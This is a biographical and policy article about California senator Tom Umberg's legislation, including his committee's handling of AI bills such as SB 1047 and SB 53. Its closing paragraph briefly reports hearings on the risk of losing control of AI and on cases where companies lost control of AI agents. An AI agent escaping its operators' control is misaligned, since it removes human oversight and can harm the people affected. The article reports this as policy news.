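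So far the program has been much smaller than either side expected. The Newsom administration had estimated that 7,000 to 12,000 people would qualify, but by July 2025 the courts had received about 2,400 petitions, partly because most counties had started only in late 2024. About 530 of the petitions had led to an agreement or a plan. Nearly all of these were voluntary agreements, so the widespread compulsion that opponents feared had not happened by then. This also raises doubts about whether the court was needed, since counties could have offered many of the same services without a judge. Supporters can answer that a hearing makes the county pay attention and gives the family someone to turn to.

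Umberg kept amending the program. In 2023 he removed the filing fee, and in 2024 he required courts to keep petitioners informed about their cases. His SB 27 (2025) extended eligibility to people who have bipolar I disorder with psychotic features, and let courts consider the program for some misdemeanor defendants who are incompetent to stand trial. These changes should lead to more petitions, but they do not add housing.

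### Alexandra's Law

Alexandra Capelouto died after taking a pill she had bought through Snapchat that contained fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that can kill in tiny amounts. Her father, Matt Capelouto, wanted to make it easier to charge dealers with homicide. Earlier Republican bills to do this had not received a hearing, so he went to Umberg, a Democrat and former prosecutor, hoping for more success.

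Umberg's bill, "Alexandra's Law", was modeled on California's drunk-driving law. A drunk driver who kills someone in California can be guilty of murder if he knew the danger and drove anyway. Courts therefore warn people convicted of drunk driving that they could face a murder charge if they do it again and someone dies. Prosecutors can later use the warning to prove what the driver knew. Under the bill, judges would have given a similar warning to people convicted of fentanyl offenses. The warning could not have helped prosecutors against a dealer with no earlier conviction, and in a later case they would still have had to prove the rest of the charge.

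Civil-liberties groups and public defenders said that longer sentences would not reduce overdoses. They also worried that drug users who share or sell small amounts might hesitate to call an ambulance for a friend if the call could lead to a murder charge. Umberg addressed that concern in another bill, SB 250 (2023), which expanded legal protection for people who report overdoses. His SB 60, from the same year, lets people seek a court order when a social media company leaves up a reported drug-sale post for more than 48 hours.

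A majority of senators signed on to Alexandra's Law, but it died in committee as SB 44 in 2023 and as SB 21 in 2024, so most of its supporters never had a chance to vote for it on the floor. Umberg then put the text into another of his bills, SB 22, which also failed in committee.

Supporters of Proposition 36, a ballot measure that raised penalties for some theft and drug crimes, adopted the warning that year and extended it to several hard drugs besides fentanyl. The measure passed in November 2024 with about 68 percent of the vote. This was a victory for Alexandra's Law, but voters were deciding on the whole measure, and the campaign featured shoplifting at least as much as fentanyl.

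### Elections and immigration agents

Umberg chaired the elections committee in his first years in the Senate. In 2020 he was a joint author of the law requiring that every active registered voter be mailed a ballot for that November's election. His last major election bill was SB 884, the Protect Our Polls Act. It came after Trump administration officials raised the possibility of sending Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents to polling places and the FBI director declined to rule out sending his own agents.

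According to Senator Tom Umberg's *Governor Newsom Signs Senator Umberg’s “Protect Our Polls Act”*, the law bars officers from making arrests within 200 feet of a polling place on Election Day, except for crimes that disrupt voting and crimes against people or property. The ban applies to all officers and covers immigration arrests, because being in the country without permission falls under neither exception. If a prohibited arrest disrupts voting, election officials can keep the polls open longer. Ballot drop-off locations must open at least 30 days before an election, so voters who are afraid of immigration agents can avoid the polls on Election Day.

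The bill was one of seven by Umberg that the State Legislature had passed by September 1, 2026, according to Senator Tom Umberg's *Umberg Legislation Advances to Governor’s Desk*. Newsom signed it on September 19, and it took effect immediately, in time for the November 3 election. Immediate effect normally requires a two-thirds vote in each house, which Democrats could supply on their own. The law runs through 2029.

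The main legal problem is that a state usually cannot tell federal officers how to do their jobs, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Umberg answered that California has constitutional authority to run its own elections. Federal law already makes it a crime for federal officials to station troops or armed agents at polling places, except to repel armed enemies. If a court struck down the arrest rule for federal agents, the longer hours and the drop-off locations could probably survive, since those are instructions to California's own election officials. Umberg was familiar with the subject from the guards he had seen in Santa Ana in 1988.

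In 2025 he also carried SB 42, which put a measure on the November 2026 ballot to lift California's 1988 ban on public financing of campaigns. His similar bill had failed the year before. Californians voted on the measure, Proposition 4, on November 3, and the secretary of state has until December 11 to certify the results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

### Term limits

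Umberg could not run for the Senate again in 2026 because of Proposition 140, which voters approved on November 6, 1990, the day he first won office. It set a lifetime limit of three terms in the Assembly and two in the Senate. His ten years out of the Legislature after 1994 did not reset the count.

| House | Limit under Proposition 140 | Elections Umberg won |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Three two-year terms | 1990, 1992, 2004 |
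| Senate | Two four-year terms | 2018, 2022 |

When Umberg was planning his return to the Assembly, the Los Angeles Times' *Umberg Hopes to Reclaim Seat in Assembly* reported that he could serve one more term there and two in the Senate, and that the Senate attracted him equally. He would therefore have had to leave the Assembly in 2006, after his third term, even if he had not run for the Senate.

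In June 2012 voters replaced these limits with a total of 12 years, which a legislator can serve in either house or divide between them. The new rule applies only to people first elected after it passed, so Umberg, first elected in 1990, stayed under the old one. Under the new rule he would have had to leave the Senate in 2022, after one term, because a second four-year term would have brought his total to 14 years, including the six he had served in the Assembly.

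California legislators take office on the first Monday in December after their election, so Umberg's Senate service ends on December 7, 2026. His successor is Avelino Valencia, a Democratic assemblyman from Anaheim.

### The Board of Equalization

Umberg won a seat on the State Board of Equalization in November 2026 and takes office on January 4, 2027. He will represent the 4th district, which includes Orange, San Diego, Riverside and Imperial counties and part of San Bernardino County. The incumbent, Mike Schaefer, had also reached his term limit.

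The Board of Equalization once had a staff of over 4,000 and collected roughly a third of California's tax revenue. In 2017, after an audit found serious problems, Governor Jerry Brown and the State Legislature took away most of its powers. According to CalMatters (2026), it now oversees the 58 county tax assessors, assesses some property that crosses county lines and hears property tax appeals. Its members meet once or twice a month and earn $185,000 a year. According to HSJ Chronicle's *Lawmakers stripped the Board of Equalization of power*, Betty Yee, a former member, wants to abolish the board and give its remaining work to another agency. Voters would have to approve abolishing it because the board is in the state constitution.

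On his campaign page *Why I'm Running*, Umberg promised to be a "watchdog" who would make large corporations pay their share. The page also credits him with writing a "No Kings" law to keep Trump off the California ballot, but no such measure appears among the bills his office lists as signed from 2022 through 2026.

His opponent was Denis Bilodeau, the Republican mayor pro tem of Orange. Bilodeau told MyNewsLA that his main goal was to protect Proposition 13, the 1978 measure that limits property taxes. In the June primary, Bilodeau won 45 percent of the vote. Umberg came second, narrowly ahead of another Democrat, Cody Petterson, who won 18 percent and said he had spent about $30,000.

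Umberg had far more money than Petterson. He moved about $1.1 million from his older campaign accounts and raised another $598,000 between December 2025 and the primary. Lawyers, law firms and their professional groups, which regularly have bills before the Senate Judiciary Committee, gave tens of thousands of dollars while he was still its chairman. John Manly, who represents survivors of child sexual abuse, gave the maximum of $19,600. Umberg had supported laws that let more survivors sue, including one that Manly's firm lobbied for. Manly told CalMatters that no one had been a stronger voice for these victims.

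Sean McMorris of California Common Cause, a group that works on government ethics, said the public could fairly see such donations as "essentially a payoff" for past votes, although he had worked with Umberg on the public financing measure. Umberg replied that he had never made a legislative decision because of a contribution.

Nothing in CalMatters' account contradicts him. Lawyers may simply give to a politician who already agrees with them, and Umberg usually sided with the Consumer Attorneys of California. But the donors had little to gain from the board. Its members, unlike legislators, must recuse themselves from decisions that affect their contributors. Petterson, who works there, also said that interested parties do not back candidates in the hope of future favors. That makes it more likely that the money was for Umberg's work in the Senate, where he could still vote on bills until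 the end of August.

State Senator Shannon Grove, a Republican, raised nearly $1.8 million from large donors for a different seat on the Board of Equalization, almost ten times as much as her Democratic opponent, Nelson Esparza. She lost, according to San Bernardino American News' *Nelson Esparza Wins California Board of Equalization Seat* (2026).

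## Chairing the Senate Judiciary Committee and its decisions on AI bills

### What a chair controls

Umberg joined the Senate Judiciary Committee when he entered the Senate in 2018, and Toni Atkins, then the President pro Tempore, made him its chair in 2021. His office's announcement, *Senator Tom Umberg Named Chair of California State Senate Judiciary Committee*, focused on the pandemic and the rising cost of lawsuits rather than technology.

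A committee chair has one vote, like any other member, but decides much of what happens before the vote. For example, the *Committee Rules* of the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, a newer committee that Umberg later joined, let the chair set hearing dates and direct the order of arguments. If a bill's author offers an amendment during a hearing, the chair decides whether it changes the bill enough to require another hearing. A bill needs a majority of the committee's members to pass.

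Umberg's staff also wrote the committee analyses, which mattered because testimony was short. At the April 2, 2024 hearing, Umberg allowed two main witnesses on each side of a bill, with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Other people could give only their name, affiliation and position. The analysis of SB 1047, a bill on frontier models heard that day, was 38 pages long.

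Umberg also held the Senate's seat on the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, and his committee oversaw the State Bar, which licenses lawyers. In February 2025 the State Bar gave a new version of the bar exam, and software failures kept many applicants from finishing it. The State Bar later disclosed that a contractor had used AI to help write some of the questions. Umberg introduced SB 47 to have the state auditor investigate the exam.

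### The "chief gatekeeper"

Many AI bills went to Umberg's committee because they allowed lawsuits, set penalties or protected personal data, all subjects the committee handled. The Assembly had a separate privacy committee, but the Senate did not have one until 2026. In April 2024, when dozens of AI bills were before the Legislature, Politico called Umberg California's "chief gatekeeper" on AI rules.

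Umberg's committee influenced AI bills more by amending them than by stopping them, and the best-known ones all got through. On April 16, 2024, three more were on the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Consent Calendar* (2024), a list of uncontroversial bills that members approve together without debate. One of them, Bill Dodd's Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, became law. Governor Newsom vetoed another, on the state's purchases of AI services.

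One such change was a shared definition of AI. Umberg said in an interview for Government Technology's *State Government Steps Up to Regulate AI, Filling Federal Void* that regulation should start with definitions people can understand, then move on to telling people when AI is making a decision about them. His committee worked out a definition with Senator Scott Wiener and others and put it into Wiener's SB 1047. The definition described AI as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. SB 1047 failed, but by 2025 nearly the same definition was in state law, and later AI bills used it.

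### SB 1047

Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters involving frontier models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or models with similar abilities. Before training one, developers had to determine whether they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to build a weapon causing mass casualties or to do $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure.

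A developer that could not rule this out could still train the model, but had to protect it from theft, build in a way to shut it down, write a safety plan and test the model after training. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

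Business groups argued that the bill required developers to show that a model was safe before training it, even though they could not test it until they had trained it. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff replied that the groups had misread the bill, which only required developers to determine whether they could rule out the danger. Staff thought most developers probably could not and would use the safeguards instead. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the dangers "speculative fiction". Staff answered that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

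The California Chamber of Commerce raised objections that were harder to answer. It said the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses, and that liability should fall on the user who intended harm. It also said developers who publish their models for anyone to download could not monitor or shut down every copy.

Staff agreed with the critics that parts of the bill were too vague. For example, it measured "similar" abilities by commonly used benchmarks without assigning anyone to choose them. But staff wanted stronger oversight than Wiener had proposed, and suggested that independent auditors check the developers' work. The committee passed the bill 9–0 after Wiener promised to keep working on its wording. The Legislature approved it that summer, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

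### Umberg's case against computing thresholds

In his veto message, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or on its actual risks. Four months later, Umberg chose the second approach in *With AI Executive Order Rescinded, California Must Lead on AI Regulation*, though he did not name SB 1047. He wanted California to regulate harms from specific uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and preferred "targeted, case-specific regulations" to "sweeping measures". He also wanted the state to follow the European Union's AI Act so that companies would not have to meet two different standards. His argument was close to the one CalChamber had made against SB 1047, which his committee had passed.

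Umberg gave floating-point operations per second as his example of a bad metric. That measures a computer's speed, while SB 1047's threshold for models was the total number of operations in training. The bill used operations per second only for computing clusters, the groups of machines on which developers train models, with a threshold of 10^20. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, and a slower one could train the same model by running longer.

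The mix-up does not defeat Umberg's argument, since he could object to either measure. But only the total has a known link to what a model can do. Wiener explained in the analysis that average performance rises predictably with the computing used in training, although performance on any one task is harder to predict. The largest models at the time had probably used about 10^25 operations. Nobody could know without testing what a model trained with ten times as many could do, so 10^26 was a sensible point at which to require tests.

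A threshold also applies before anyone has misused a model. A rule about AI in hiring or medicine takes effect when someone uses AI for that purpose, so it would not make a developer check whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The threshold also exempted nearly all small companies. Its main weakness, as business groups said, is that smaller models can be dangerous too and any fixed number becomes outdated as training methods improve.

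Umberg's advice to follow Europe does not fit well with his opposition to thresholds. The EU's AI Act mostly regulates AI by use, as he wanted, but it also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047.

### SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. When the bill reached Umberg's committee on April 8, it contained only two measures: a plan for CalCompute, a public computing center for researchers and others who cannot afford the large computers that AI companies use, and protections for employees who warned about serious dangers at AI companies. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), nobody filed opposition in time for the hearing.

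The protection for employees was more typical of the committee's work. An employee who sued had to show that the warning had contributed to the company's retaliation. The company then had to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the warning. This helps employees because the company usually holds the records of why it fired someone. The rule also used a computing threshold, covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model. All 13 members, including Umberg, voted for the bill less than three months after his commentary.

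Wiener added the main safety rules to the bill later, in the Assembly, using a June 2025 report by experts whom Newsom had convened after his veto. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the new version required the largest developers to publish their methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report on those risks when they release a new model. It also required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it did not set a minimum level of safety for models.

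SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits, which Umberg's staff had recommended for SB 1047, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The Senate had passed the narrow version 37–0 in May. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 in September without sending the bill back to Umberg's committee. Newsom signed it on September 29. The committee had voted 13–0 for the bill before California's frontier safety rules were added, so it never voted on those rules.

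### Who pays when AI causes harm

Jerry McNerney's SB 813, one of two other 2025 bills about liability, would have let private organizations chosen by the attorney general certify AI products as safe. If a certified product then injured someone, its developer and the businesses using it could have avoided paying damages unless they had caused the harm intentionally. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organizations.

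Supporters, including prominent AI researchers, argued that the technology changed too fast for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could update standards faster. Staff liked the idea of outside experts checking AI products, but not the immunity. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), they described a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Staff also expected certifying organizations to compete for customers by lowering their standards.

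McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had been careful, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. This removed most of the benefit for developers, since someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. It may also have removed much of their reason to seek the voluntary certification. The bill moved on to the Senate Appropriations Committee but did not become law that year.

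Under Maggy Krell's bill AB 316, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gives the example of a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about $812.

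Staff acknowledged that they knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, so AB 316 was mostly a precaution. CalChamber and TechNet, another industry group, worried that judges would also exclude evidence that someone else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Staff replied that defendants could still present such evidence and that the injured person had to prove every other part of the case. Newsom signed the bill in October 2025.

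In both analyses, staff reasoned that companies take more care when they may have to pay for the harm they cause. The Consumer Attorneys of California, with whom Umberg usually agreed, opposed SB 813 and supported AB 316. The analyses are weaker evidence of Umberg's views than his commentary, because staff wrote them. But the changes to SB 813 came from a committee he chaired, and they fit his long career as a trial lawyer.

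### Washington and copyright

In 2025 Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI. A U.S. House budget bill that spring would have barred state AI laws for ten years, according to Axios' *California AI bills advance as Congress considers state-level regulation ban* (2025). The U.S. Senate removed the ban in July. On December 8 President Trump announced that he would limit state regulation through an executive order instead.

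Umberg was at Stanford University that day for a hearing on AI and copyright. According to the Daily Journal's *Umberg pooh-poohs Trump plan to limit state AI oversight* (2025), he said one federal standard would be better, but that Congress was not going to write one. He therefore objected to federal preemption on practical grounds, because it would remove California's rules without replacing them. That objection would be much weaker if Congress passed a serious AI law.

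Preemption is an older problem in copyright because copyright is almost entirely federal law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 412 would have required developers of generative AI to keep records of the copyrighted works they trained on and to tell owners who asked whether their works were included. The Assembly passed the bill in 2025, but Bauer-Kahan postponed it to 2026. Supporters could argue that it only required disclosure and gave owners no new rights over their works. Developers could answer that it was still a state attempt to enforce federal copyright.

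### Rules for lawyers and arbitrators

Umberg's own first AI bill, SB 444 in 2019, would have asked the University of California to let two of its law schools develop AI tools for people who go to court without a lawyer. It died in an Assembly committee.

By 2026 Umberg was concerned that lawyers trusted AI too much. Lawyers and judges had repeatedly relied on false AI output, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026). A chatbot can invent a realistic court decision, and a lawyer who does not check it may cite it to a judge.

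Umberg's SB 574 prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. The version that passed the Senate in January also required them to protect clients' confidential information when using AI, and to personally read and verify every source they cite in court papers, according to *California's SB 574*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. It required arbitrators, who decide disputes privately instead of a court, to take full responsibility for their decisions. Another law firm, Reed Smith (2026), noted that the early version would have kept an AI arbitrator, already offered by a large arbitration organization, out of California cases.

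Much of this was not new for lawyers, who already had to keep clients' secrets and could be sanctioned for false citations. SB 574 also turned Judicial Council guidance into law, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk*. The rules for arbitrators may matter more, because a losing party usually has little chance to appeal an arbitrator's mistake, but the early version of the bill set no penalty for arbitrators who broke the rules.

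No legislator voted against SB 574 on the floor of either house, and Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. It is a good example of the regulation Umberg had called for in his commentary, because it addresses one use of AI and a known harm, regardless of the model's size.

### The new privacy committee

In his last year, Umberg lost some of his control over which bills advanced, when a new committee took over part of the Judiciary Committee's work. Monique Limón, who became President pro Tempore in November 2025, created the Senate committee on privacy, digital technologies and consumer protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *New California Senate Leader Limón Spotlights Data Protection* (2025). Christopher Cabaldon became its chair, and Umberg was an ordinary member. The Judiciary Committee also lost experience with AI when its deputy chief counsel, Christian Kurpiewski, became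 the new committee's senior staff member. His initials are on the analyses of SB 1047, SB 53, SB 813 and AB 316.

Bills on privacy and digital technology now had their own committee, but Judiciary still had a role when they raised legal questions. It heard SB 574 in January. In April it approved SB 1119, Steve Padilla's bill on chatbots and children's safety, according to AI Law Wiki's *California AI Bills Committee April 22 2026* (2026).

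Cabaldon's committee also took up the risks of frontier models. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Hearings* (2026) lists an October 21 session with material from METR, which evaluates AI models, on the risk of losing control of AI. Six days later, at an Assembly hearing on SB 53, lawmakers questioned executives about cases in which their companies had lost control of AI agents. Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) reports that Bauer-Kahan promised a package of new safety bills for the next session, which begins as Umberg leaves the Senate.
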